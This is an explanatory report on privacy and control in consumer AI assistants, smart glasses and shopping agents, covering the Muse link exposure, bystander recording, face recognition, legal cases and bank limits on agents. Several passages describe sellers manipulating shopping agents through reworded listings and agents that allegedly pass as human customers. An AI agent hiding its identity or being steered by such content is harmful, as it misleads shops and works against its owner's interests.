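### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's alternative is to let requests leave the phone but design the servers so that its own staff can't read them. As Apple described Private Cloud Compute in 2024, a request goes through these steps:

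1. Each server proves to the phone cryptographically which software it is running.
2. The phone checks that software against a public log. If it isn't listed, the phone won't send the request.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only the approved servers can read it, and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address.
4. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and discards the data. Its software has no tool that would let an administrator log in and look.

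A company's promise not to look at data ordinarily depends on its staff and rules. With this system, a dishonest employee would have to change the software to see the data, and the change would either appear in the public log or stop phones from using the server.

Apple still collects some information about each request. Under Apple's September policy, this may include the request's approximate size, the feature that made it and how long it took, but none of this is linked to the owner's account. Owners can turn on a log of the requests that left their phone and export it.

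Outside researchers can download the server software, run it on a Mac and look for ways it might leak data. Apple published the source code of some components and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Researchers can also confirm that the software they examined matches an entry in the log. They can't remotely rule out tampering with a chip in the data centre, so the scheme still requires trust in the hardware that produces the proof.

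Apple (2026) makes the same promise for Siri AI and again says outside experts can verify it. Google's part in developing the models doesn't by itself expose users' data, because requests don't have to go to the company that developed a model. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes Federighi as saying of Siri requests, "They're never accessible to anyone."

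The location of the servers matters more, because the 2024 design used Apple's own chips, whereas Apple's largest model now runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. The encryption and the public log could work the same way there, but the proof in step 1 presumably depends partly on Nvidia's hardware, and Google's staff control the building. Outsiders therefore have more to verify than in 2024, and findings about the original servers don't automatically apply to the new ones.

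Private Cloud Compute also covers only part of what Siri AI does. A question about current events may go to a search service with its own privacy policy. If Siri acts through another company's app, that company's rules apply. The Next Web reported before the launch that owners would be able to route Siri requests to rival chatbots such as Claude or Gemini, which would then receive those requests. The owner's copy of a chat stays until they remove it. EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage*, citing a Bloomberg report from before the launch, listed the automatic deletion options as 30 days, one year or never.

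### The lawsuits over recordings

All three makers of conventional assistants have paid to settle cases about voice recordings, and all three denied wrongdoing.

| Case | Allegation | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| US government against Amazon, 2023 | Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failed to delete data when parents asked | $25 million |
| Owners against Apple, filed 2019 | Siri recorded private conversations after false activations, and Apple disclosed them to others | $95 million |
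| Owners against Google, filed 2019 | Google Assistant recorded private conversations after false activations, and Google used them for advertising, among other purposes | $68 million |

The case about children rested on a US privacy law that protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that investigated, alleged that Amazon kept the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition, since children talk differently from adults. When parents deleted a recording, Amazon allegedly kept the transcript. Besides the penalty, the settlement required Amazon to delete some of the data and barred it from using that data to improve its products.

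Amazon responded that it had worked with the FTC before launching its children's service. It also said that it requires a parent's verified consent and lets parents decide how long it keeps recordings.

Apple agreed to its $95 million settlement, about nine hours of its profit at the time, around the end of 2024. People who had owned a Siri device in the previous decade and reported an accidental activation during a private conversation could claim up to $20 per device for at most five devices. Some owners said they had received ads for products they had only talked about. Apple denied ever using Siri data for marketing, and no court decided who was right. Google agreed to its $68 million settlement in January 2026.

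Settlements like these leave open how often the devices recorded people by mistake and what the companies did with those recordings. A trial might bring out internal figures, and one is at least possible, since a federal judge in Seattle allowed a suit over Alexa recordings to proceed as a nationwide class action in July 2025.

### How thousands of Muse conversations became public

The Muse chats exposed in October 2026 were conversations that owners had chosen to share, through links that Meta had built in a way that let strangers find them. The exposure didn't involve a false activation, a reviewer or a break-in.

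When an owner shared a chat, Muse created a web page that anyone with the link could open. Many services do this and put a long random code in the link so that nobody can guess it. Muse put its code in the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server, along with the title of the chat. Claroc, the security company that discovered the problem, gave an invented example of a hostname that began "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3".

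Before a browser can open a page, it has to look up the hostname in the domain name system (DNS), which matches hostnames to numeric addresses. Some security companies collect these lookups in searchable archives, mainly to trace attacks. A Muse link's hostname contained both the title and the secret code, so both could end up in an archive the first time a recipient opened the link. If Meta had put the code after the hostname, the lookup wouldn't have included it.

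Claroc searched one commercial archive for Muse's sharing domain and found more than 6,800 links. The researchers had expected this to be hard work, but "it took one query" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information*), and they didn't have to log in. Meta had asked search engines not to index the pages, but that didn't stop an archive of lookups from recording the links. The researchers also found over 75 of the pages saved on a public scanning service.

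They opened a few hundred of the links. Most of the pages were unremarkable, such as event calendars. Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta Muse*, and TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) describe the sensitive ones:

- a small-business owner's loan application, with the amount
- a marketing company's revenue review, prepared for its chief executive
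- a to-do list containing a bank's fraud warning, part of an account number and details of transactions
- a property investor's report with addresses, mortgages and income
- a company's holiday calendar, with employees' names
- notes for a confidential recruitment call with an AI laboratory, including the contact's name and the time

Claroc reported the problem to Meta on October 8 and published its findings on October 18. On October 20, after press enquiries, Meta suspended sharing while it considered "changes to how these links can be discovered". None of 40 pages that had been open before could be opened that day.

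Closing the pages didn't remove their titles from the archives, and a title such as "loan application" followed by a shop's name reveals a lot. Meta had told users on its help page that anyone with a link could read the chat and that the link would not expire, according to Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026). The warning was accurate, but an owner who sent a link to one colleague had no reason to think it would enter a searchable list.

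The figure of 6,800 is a count of links, not of sensitive conversations or people harmed. Claroc didn't ask the owners whether they minded the pages being public. It found no sign that anyone had misused the pages, but it couldn't rule out that others had run the same search. The count probably misses some chats, because the archive would not include links that nobody opened.

### Why an agent's records reveal more than a list of commands

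Someone who read a month of commands to a conventional smart speaker could work out when the household gets up, what music it likes and perhaps when it goes on holiday. The commands would rarely include sensitive details about the owner's life, because the speaker has no function that needs them.

An agent needs personal details to do its job. Suppose an owner says, "Move Thursday's hospital appointment and tell work I'll be out." The words alone reveal that the owner has a hospital appointment. To carry out the request, the agent may read the calendar, find the hospital's email, look up the manager's address and write a message. Its records could include the name of the department, the reason for the visit, the owner's employer and what the owner told the employer. The owner never entered these details in a form and may not remember that some were in the email.

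The leaked Muse pages include a revenue review and a mortgage report, which someone could hardly produce with a device used only to set kitchen timers. With permission, Muse can also read phone notifications, which gives it material the owner never asked it to use.

Long-term memory adds to this by gathering facts from separate occasions. One request mentions a pharmacy, another a support group, and a third a day off every second Friday. Each reveals little on its own, but a summary that combines them might amount to a diagnosis. Language models are good at this kind of inference. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether models could infer personal details such as location, income and sex from ordinary Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

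Makers want this memory because it makes an assistant more useful. Apple seems to see the risk as well, since heise online's *New chatbot Siri* reported before the launch that Apple would deliberately limit Siri's memory. Human Resources Director also cites late-September reports of a separate Muse flaw, found by an outside researcher, that could have exposed a user's whole workspace in Meta's cloud.

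Memory also makes deletion harder to understand. If an Alexa+ owner says, "Remember that I'm allergic to penicillin," and later deletes the recording and transcript, Amazon may still keep a record of the allergy because the owner asked Alexa to remember it. To remove that record, the owner has to find and delete it separately.

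## What happens to the privacy of people nearby?

A device's owner can delete a recording in the app, but a friend whose voice is on it has no account, has never read the privacy policy and may not know that the recording exists.

### Why the owner's consent doesn't cover anyone else

Suppose someone wearing a recording pendant has lunch with a colleague, who mentions she is leaving her husband. The owner agreed to the maker's terms, so the pendant sends the conversation to a server for a summary. But the secret is the colleague's, and she would suffer most if it got out. In a comment that the University of Oxford (2026) published in July, the researcher Janusz Swierczynski argues that individual control over data can't solve this problem, because recording devices now give people so much data about each other.

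Home speakers have bystanders too. A visitor can at least see the speaker and ask the host to mute it, but asking may be harder for a cleaner or nanny, who spends hours near it and depends on the owner for wages. In *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes* (2022), Bernd, Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 childcare workers in the United States about their employers' cameras. The power imbalance affected whether the workers felt able to set conditions on how employers used the footage.

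A smart speaker stays in one home, where most people within its range can learn that it is there, but smart glasses go wherever their owner goes. A picture taken in a clinic's waiting room can reveal that a stranger is ill, and in a school most bystanders are children. Smart glasses are also quickly becoming more common. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market figures showing that shipments of models without displays more than doubled in 2025.

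### What bystanders notice and want

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 people in China as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers of camera glasses. Both groups considered the same six scenes, including a travel video in the street and a workout video in a gym full of strangers. On average, wearers rated recording as reasonable in every scene, but only barely in the gym (4.2 on a seven-point scale). Bystanders were most worried about the gym, at 5.5. They also wanted wearers to ask first and limit sharing, but wearers were less willing to do either.

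Depending on the scene, 52% to 80% of bystanders expected to avoid the camera, and 26% to 51% expected to ask the wearer to stop. Real encounters may go differently. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes Brian X. Chen, a New York Times reporter who took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Meta glasses on trains, trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet because, as Chen points out, staring at a stranger's glasses is rude.

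The survey can't show how often people notice the light, because the researchers first gave everyone photographs of it and explained its meaning. Even so, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought it was sufficient. The table lists what else they wanted.

| Extra notice | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| A sound | 72% | 59% |
| A more visible light or display | 61% | 47% |
| A notification on nearby phones | 41% | 25% |
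| The wearer telling people | 35% | 60% |

Wearers most preferred to tell people themselves, which lets the wearer decide whether to do it. Bystanders preferred signals that don't depend on that choice. The bystanders came from university mailing lists and most participants had degrees, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public or for other countries.

### Recording lights

All of Meta's AI glasses have a white light on the front that blinks when the owner takes a photo or video for their gallery. Chen's experience and *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos made by wearers, suggest that people can miss it, though Meta advertises it as "a light you can't miss" in *Privacy, built in every pair*. In the study, wearers found the light hard to see by day, many bystanders didn't know what it was for, and one wearer liked how "sneaky" the glasses were.

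European regulators had warned Meta that the light on an earlier model, Ray-Ban Stories, was too small, according to the campaign group EPIC's *Daily Beast* (2023). On the next generation, Meta made the light blink and widened it from 0.9 to 2 millimetres, about five times the area.

The next generation's camera also stops working if something covers the light. Some people responded by destroying the light, and in July 2026 Meta (2026) announced an update to detect that. A month later, Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) reported that the glasses had been checking for a blocked light only at the start of a recording, and that Meta was already sending out a fix. These measures probably stop casual misuse, but judging by this history, determined people are likely to keep finding ways around them.

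A more basic gap is that the light doesn't signal every use of the camera. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) says that on newer glasses the light stays off when the wearer uses the camera to ask the AI a question, such as what a menu means. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked constantly, and that a wearer who wants a translation isn't trying to keep or share a picture. Meta also promises other protections for these images, such as removing key identifying information. The first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, use the light in both cases, so a bystander would have to recognise the model to know what it means when the light is off.

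Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, relays a Financial Times report that Meta is testing "super-sensing" glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds. Executives had discussed leaving the recording light off. Meta would not store the raw audio or photos or let the owner view them, and the plans could change.

A better indicator light is hard to design because wearers want conflicting things from it. The 15 people who kept diaries for *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024) wanted an indicator that bystanders would notice but that wouldn't draw attention to the wearer.

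### Sounds, blurring, deleted voices and missing cameras

A shutter sound has similar problems. Meta considers it impractical to make one audible at a distance, and Tom's Guide's *Smart glasses vs. regular glasses* notes that background noise easily drowns out the existing click. A louder spoken notice would work better but annoy more people. In a second study, Wang and colleagues asked ten pairs, each made up of a design researcher and an experienced wearer, to rate twelve safeguards. One wearer called a loud voice during photography "so awkward".

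Automatic shut-off in sensitive places such as changing rooms scored highest for protecting privacy, with 6.8 out of 7 from the researchers and 6.0 from the wearers. But participants were judging descriptions and mock-ups. In practice, satellite positioning can't distinguish a gym from the café on the floor above, and someone would have to maintain a list of sensitive places.

Face blurring also scored well, at about 5.5. BystandAR, a research system from 2023, uses the wearer's gaze and the direction of sounds to work out who is in the conversation, and hides everyone else. It protected about 98% of bystanders in its creators' tests. If that rate held in a crowd of 50, one person would still be visible on average. Blurring also uses power, and even without it, one wearer in the study could record only four ten-minute videos on a charge. Bystanders cannot check whether the software is running,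 or whether it blurs faces before the picture leaves the glasses or only before an employee looks at it.

Software can try to delete other people's voices in a similar way. Limitless, a start-up that Meta bought in December 2025, announced a "consent mode" for its recording pendant, which would leave out an unfamiliar person's voice until they agreed aloud. This depends on speaker recognition, which is weakest on short remarks. The owner's replies may also reveal what a deleted voice said. If a friend shares a medical result and the owner replies, "So the test was positive?", the transcript still contains the friend's news. Public tests of voice deletion in finished products are hard to find.

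A physical cover may be more convincing than any of these. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people strongly preferred a shutter to a light, because they could see that the camera was blocked.

Meta now also sells glasses without a camera. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* describes two styles that start at $349 and are slightly lighter than the camera models. The analyst thinks Meta began work on them before the backlash against camera glasses, to reduce weight and price. The new glasses can't film anyone in a changing room, but they still have microphones, and a bystander may not be able to tell them from a pair with a camera.

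### The contractors who reviewed footage

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, published interviews with workers in Nairobi who had seen footage from Meta's glasses. The workers were employed by Sama, a company that Meta paid to label images and video to train its AI. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one said, as Fortune (2026) reports. Workers also described footage that showed bank details and people using the toilet or having sex.

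Some of those people were probably the owners, but others were partners, relatives or guests. An owner who shares data for AI training may have accepted a policy that allows human review, but the person walking out of the bathroom did not agree to any policy.

Meta says only the owner can see their photos and videos "unless you choose to share them," and sharing includes using Meta AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that contractors may then review the material, after filtering meant to protect privacy and remove identifying information. If the workers' accounts are accurate, the filter missed a lot or wasn't designed to remove intimate scenes. This also weakens Meta's reason for leaving the light off during AI questions, because contractors may look at a picture even if the wearer doesn't want to keep it.

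Britain's data protection regulator wrote to Meta asking for answers, according to Outlook India's *Meta AI Glasses Showed Sensitive Bank Details, Naked People, Porn To Workers*. Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the Swedish report, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Changing contractors doesn't by itself reduce how much footage people review.

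Owners of Meta's glasses sued the company in the United States, and on August 31 their lawyers expanded the case to cover bystanders (The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them*, 2026). One of the lawyers told Fortune (2026) that many people who had never bought the glasses had contacted the law firm about being filmed. The court has not yet decided whether bystanders can bring claims.

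### Face recognition

A photograph of a stranger reveals far more if software can attach a name to it. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed how to do this with ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses. They streamed video from the glasses to a computer, which picked out faces and submitted them to a public face search engine. A language model extracted a likely name from the web pages the search returned. Other public databases then supplied home addresses and phone numbers. The students didn't release their code, but every part of the method already existed. A phone camera would have worked too, and the main advantage of the glasses was that they made the filming less obvious.

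A faceprint is the equivalent of a voiceprint for a face, and software looks for similar ones in a database. The size of the database matters a great deal:

expected false matches = f × N

where f is the chance that two different people's faceprints match and N is the number of people in the database. If f is one in a million (an illustrative figure), a search among 50 million people gives about 50 false matches. A search among the owner's 500 contacts gives 0.0005. A feature that names only people the owner knows would therefore make fewer mistakes and expose fewer strangers. But it still has to scan a stranger's face to find out that the person isn't a contact.

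In early June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag in the app that accompanies Meta's smart glasses. The feature didn't appear to be switched on, and Meta maintained that it was only exploring the technology, but the main components had been in the app since January (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). According to Constantin (2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*), the code turned faces into biometric signatures and stored the ones it didn't recognise on the phone. Meta removed the code within days and denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report.

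As far as public reporting shows, Meta still hasn't released face recognition for its glasses. Removing code from an app is easy to reverse and doesn't affect other companies. Yuan and colleagues note that some smart glasses already support face recognition and can generate a contact card for the person in view.

### What the law requires

In most places, the answer depends on whether the device records sound, images or a faceprint.

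| Law | What it requires | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law and most states | Consent of one person in the conversation | The wearer's own consent is enough if they are taking part |
| California and about ten other states | Consent of everyone in a private conversation | Talk that anyone could overhear may not count as private |
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Written notice and consent before collecting a faceprint or voiceprint | An ordinary photograph isn't a faceprint |
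| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A legal basis for recording and, normally, telling people about it | Exempts purely personal or household use |

Suppose an owner uses a wearable to take notes while talking to a doctor. In New York, only one party to a conversation has to consent to the recording, so the owner's consent is enough. In California, the doctor must agree as well. If the device also picks up two patients talking quietly across the room, the owner's consent doesn't cover their conversation, even in New York, because the owner isn't part of it. US recording-consent laws generally cover sound but usually not silent video, so taking the camera off a pair of glasses removes the part these laws restrict least.

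It is unclear how far a device's recording light counts as asking people nearby for permission. Virtual Reality News cites Purdue Global Law School's view that a blinking light sometimes qualifies as legal notice but often isn't enough by itself.

The Illinois law is unusually strong because people can sue without proving a financial loss, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In March 2025, a federal judge approved a settlement of claims under the law against Clearview AI, which had built a face search engine from web photos of people who never signed up for it. The settlement gave the people in the photos a claim to 23% of the company, a stake then worth about $52 million.

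A 2024 appeals ruling is closer to the case of glasses. It concerned a man who didn't use Facebook but sued because its software had analysed his face in friends' photos. The court accepted that the law protects non-users but ruled against him because the numbers Facebook generated couldn't be used to identify anyone. Whether NameTag's signatures could be used to identify people may become a central question. Two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over NameTag in September 2026, as AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reports, although Meta had never released the feature.

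In another case about consent that month, a federal judge in California dismissed a claim that Meta had secretly collected Facebook users' voiceprints, because the man who sued had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). Meta can't use that defence against a bystander who never had an account, but bystanders have difficulty proving that a particular pair of glasses recorded them.

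In the EU, an owner who films a family birthday is probably exempt from the GDPR, but the exemption is narrow. In 2014 the EU's highest court refused to apply it to a man whose home security camera also covered the street. The exemption also doesn't cover the company that receives the footage, which needs its own legal basis. In December 2025 the same court ruled that a Stockholm transport company whose ticket inspectors wore body cameras had to inform people at the time of recording. The company can put the main points on a sign and provide the rest elsewhere. It is hard to see how someone wearing camera glasses could do the same for everyone they pass.

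### Bans by venues and employers

Private venues can make their own rules without waiting for the courts. The cruise line MSC prohibits smart glasses in the public areas of its ships. Employers can also forbid them in meetings or on hospital wards. In February 2026, a judge in Los Angeles warned people in her courtroom that she would hold them in contempt if they recorded with AI glasses, after members of Mark Zuckerberg's party arrived wearing them.

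A ban is hard to enforce because staff have to recognise the glasses, which makers design to look ordinary. Many owners also have prescription lenses and may be unable to see clearly if a receptionist tells them to take their glasses off. A venue could ask owners to carry a normal pair, or accept a visible cover over the camera. Without such rules, bystanders have to protect themselves. Fortune (2026) describes people trying software and physical tricks to avoid being filmed, not all of which work.

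### The case for allowing them

A blind person may need the camera most in places where others least want one, such as a clinic or a crowded shop. The glasses can read a form or find the right door while leaving both hands free for a cane or a guide dog. Face recognition could tell the wearer who has just joined a meeting, which sighted people can see at a glance. Banning every camera would take this help away, so a venue with good reason to ban recording may still need an exception for assistance. The exception would be easier to accept if the glasses discarded each image after answering the wearer's question.

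Defenders of wearable AI devices point out that people already film others in public with their phones. The comparison is fair for a busy street, where anyone may appear in a tourist's video. It is weaker in a conversation or a bathroom, where people can see a raised phone and object but may not notice that a wearable is recording.

Recording can also protect people with little power. A teenager's phone video was central to the conviction of the police officer who murdered George Floyd in 2020, and most US federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police in public. Camera glasses would let a witness film with their hands free and in view. Someone living with a violent partner may need to record in secret, so a recording light that can't be switched off could put them in danger. California's all-party consent rule has an exception for gathering evidence of domestic violence and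 certain other crimes.

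## Who controls an agent's purchases, and who bears the cost of a mistake?

On a shop's website, people compare products and approve the payment themselves. An agent does most of this for its owner, so the agent's maker has a lot of influence over what the owner buys. Shops and banks can also refuse to deal with the agent.

### A pair of shoes, from request to refund

An owner tells a pocket agent, "Get me running shoes like my last pair, for under $120." The purchase then goes through six stages.

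| Stage | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The owner names a kind of shoe and a price limit, but no shop, colour or model | The owner |
| Choice | The agent searches several shops and settles on one pair | The agent's maker, and the shops that admit or block the agent |
| Approval | The agent asks, "I found your running shoes for $115. Shall I order them?" | The owner, relying on the agent's summary |
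| Payment | Software enters a stored card number or a one-time number | The card issuer, which can refuse |
| Delivery | The shop sends what the agent ordered | The shop |
| Refund | The owner returns the shoes or disputes the payment | The shop and the card issuer, within the law |

A results page might show twenty pairs of shoes, with prices, ratings and a "sponsored" label where a seller has paid for the position. The agent's spoken question mentions only one pair, so the owner can't tell that another shop has the same shoes for $95, or whether anyone paid for this pair to come first. They can ask for alternatives, but the agent chooses those too. Alexa also used to offer one product at a time, but its owner at least knew that the order would go to Amazon.

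### How assistants and agents choose

*Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct test of a voice assistant's choices. It compared the products Alexa chose for 1,000 shopping queries with Amazon's desktop search results. For about 68% of the queries, the desktop search ranked at least one product above Alexa's choice. In a survey covering 30 queries on which the two differed, participants preferred the top desktop result about 73% of the time. Amazon's desktop ranking isn't neutral either, but the study shows that people who shopped by voice often got a product they would not have picked from a screen.

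There is also some evidence that Alexa favoured Amazon's own brands. The consultancy Bain reported in 2017 that in categories where Amazon had its own brand, Alexa recommended it first 17% of the time, although these brands made up only about 2% of units sold. A fair ranking might also have put Amazon's products first fairly often if they were cheap and well rated, but the gap is wide enough to justify repeating the test on Alexa+.

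Language-model agents have biases that affect what they buy, and some of these differ between models. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. All the models favoured the top row of the page, but they differed in which column they preferred. They tended to avoid products marked "sponsored" and to choose ones that the shop endorsed. A seller could also gain considerable market share by having another AI model make small changes to a product's description. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which agents bought from other agents, found that buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

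Newer models may have weaker biases, but whoever arranges a page or answers an agent first can probably influence the agent without paying its maker. The models' tendency to avoid sponsored products would help owners, though a maker that sells advertising could remove it through training.

Neither experiment tested whether a company's agent favours that company's products or advertisers, and public tests of Alexa for Shopping or Muse for this bias are hard to find. Both makers have a motive to build it in, since Amazon sells its own brands and both companies sell advertising. TechSpot notes that Muse can already order the Muse Charm for a user, but this isn't a sign of bias when the user asks for the Charm by name. A better test would be to ask Muse many times for "a pocket AI device" and count how often it suggests a competitor's.

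### Why Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon wants people to use its own agent, Alexa for Shopping. The company says more than 400 million customers used it in twelve months (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*), but that figure includes people who didn't let it buy anything. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said US customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may not be the cause, because people planning a large purchase have more reason to ask for help. It is also unclear whether spending more is good for the customer.

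Jassy acknowledged that Amazon expects to work with general agents, but called shopping through them "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly." Meta says shopping is already the most common use of Muse.

On September 20, Amazon began blocking Muse from its store. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the agent, and Meta had declined. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, lists security, privacy and transparency as Amazon's stated concerns. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, gives the details:

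- Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details.
- It doesn't identify itself while browsing, and Meta never told Amazon that it would use the store.
- It collects data from customers' accounts.
- It bypasses Amazon's personalised pages, so it may show people products that don't fit their shopping history.

In its launch announcement, Meta partly answers the first point by promising that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". Both companies could be right. Meta can store a password without showing it to the agent, but Amazon still has to trust Meta to keep it safe.

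The complaint about identification is harder to dismiss. Shops look for automated visitors to catch fraud, and agents that pass for human customers are harder to detect. But an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block, so its maker has little reason to disclose it to a competitor. Amazon's argument about personalisation is the weakest, because an agent with access to its owner's email may be able to infer their tastes quite well, and Amazon's personalised pages also carry advertising.

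Amazon compares Muse to a food delivery app, which needs a restaurant's agreement before it takes orders. Muse's defenders could reply that Muse is more like a personal assistant using the customer's account. Neither comparison is enough to determine how much control a shop should have over the software its customers use.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can shop. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and posed as a human user. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves, according to IAPP. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025) and argued that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising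 and upselling (Jones Day, 2026).

A district judge sided with Amazon in March 2026 and barred Comet's agent from customers' accounts while the case continued. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. The main question was who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US hacking law.

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the design of Perplexity's agent, Comet, affected the court's ruling. Comet runs on the customer's own computer, which requests Amazon's pages as any browser does. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. On the evidence it had, the court concluded that it is the customer who accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law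 failed for the same reason.

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not setting up "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, and confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what this means for customers, whom Amazon might now pursue instead of Perplexity.

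On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. This appears to be the latest major step, and no court has yet made a final decision on Amazon's claims.

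The ruling may not help Muse much. Perplexity benefited most from the fact that Comet's requests to Amazon came from the customer's own computer, but Muse's requests come from a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Meta could still argue that the customer directs that machine. Most other wearable agents also run on servers, so they are likely to have the same problem. VisionClaw is closer to Comet because it can run its agent on the customer's own Mac.

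The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to admit any agent. Amazon can keep using technical blocks, and a Muse owner who wants something from Amazon has to order it there.

### Why banks limit agents

On October 13 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting in them. "You don't want rogue agents," he told investors (Hong, 2026). The bank still lets customers share data through approved intermediaries such as Plaid, which connects Muse to people's balances, transactions and investments.

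PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest US banks now block agents that use a customer's login. In November JPMorgan also began blocking purchases by agents using card numbers that customers had given them. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal.

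Banks have good reason to be strict about logins, because a customer who hands over their password lets the agent do anything they can do in the account, including sending their savings to a stranger. Hong also mentions a campaign in which criminals' AI agents stole more than 600,000 card records. Those thefts are a reason for shops and banks to improve their security, but they show little about the risk from an agent that a customer has chosen. JPMorgan, which is building its own tools, may also not want another company's agent coming between it and its customers.

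Less sweeping limits are possible. Scalable Capital, a German investment platform, lets customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money. For purchases, the payment company Stripe gives the agent a single-use virtual card number. If the bank caps such a number at $120, the agent can't use it to pay twice or start a subscription. PYMNTS reports that shops dislike these cards because they count as commercial cards and cost more to accept.

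### Who pays for the wrong shoes?

The owner wanted road shoes, but the agent ordered the trail version of the same model for $115. The shop sent what the agent ordered and doesn't take returns on sale items. Who bears the loss depends on the contract with the shop, the rules governing the payment and the agent maker's terms.

In the United States, a shop can normally hold the owner to an order their agent places. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can make a binding contract even if nobody reviews the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also accepts such contracts if the software's action is legally attributable to the person they bind. The model law's official comments treat software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, but leave room for courts to reconsider as software becomes more autonomous.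 Courts have had little chance to decide whether an owner must pay when an agent ignores a clear instruction, such as a price limit.

The model law lets people cancel an order they placed by mistake if the shop's software gave them no chance to correct it. This probably won't help when an agent makes the mistake, because it is unclear whether the agent's mistake counts as the owner's, and most shops show a confirmation page, even if the owner never sees it. The US also has no general right to cancel an online purchase.

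US federal law lets a credit card issuer hold a customer liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. An owner who connected the card so that the agent could shop will find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority. The debit card rules protect customers even less. If a customer gives a card to someone who then spends beyond what was allowed, the customer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank to stop that person's payments.

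The debit rules were written for people, and no settled law extends them to AI agents. Treating the agent as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did, might hurt the owner, because the bank can then argue that the owner made the payment. The court limited its reasoning to computer access, so applying it to payments is an argument by analogy.

Credit card customers have a separate right to dispute goods that the shop did not deliver as agreed. Federal debit card law has no equivalent, although the card networks' own rules may help. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) also notes this difference. The credit card right wouldn't help with the trail shoes, since the shop delivered what the agent agreed to buy.

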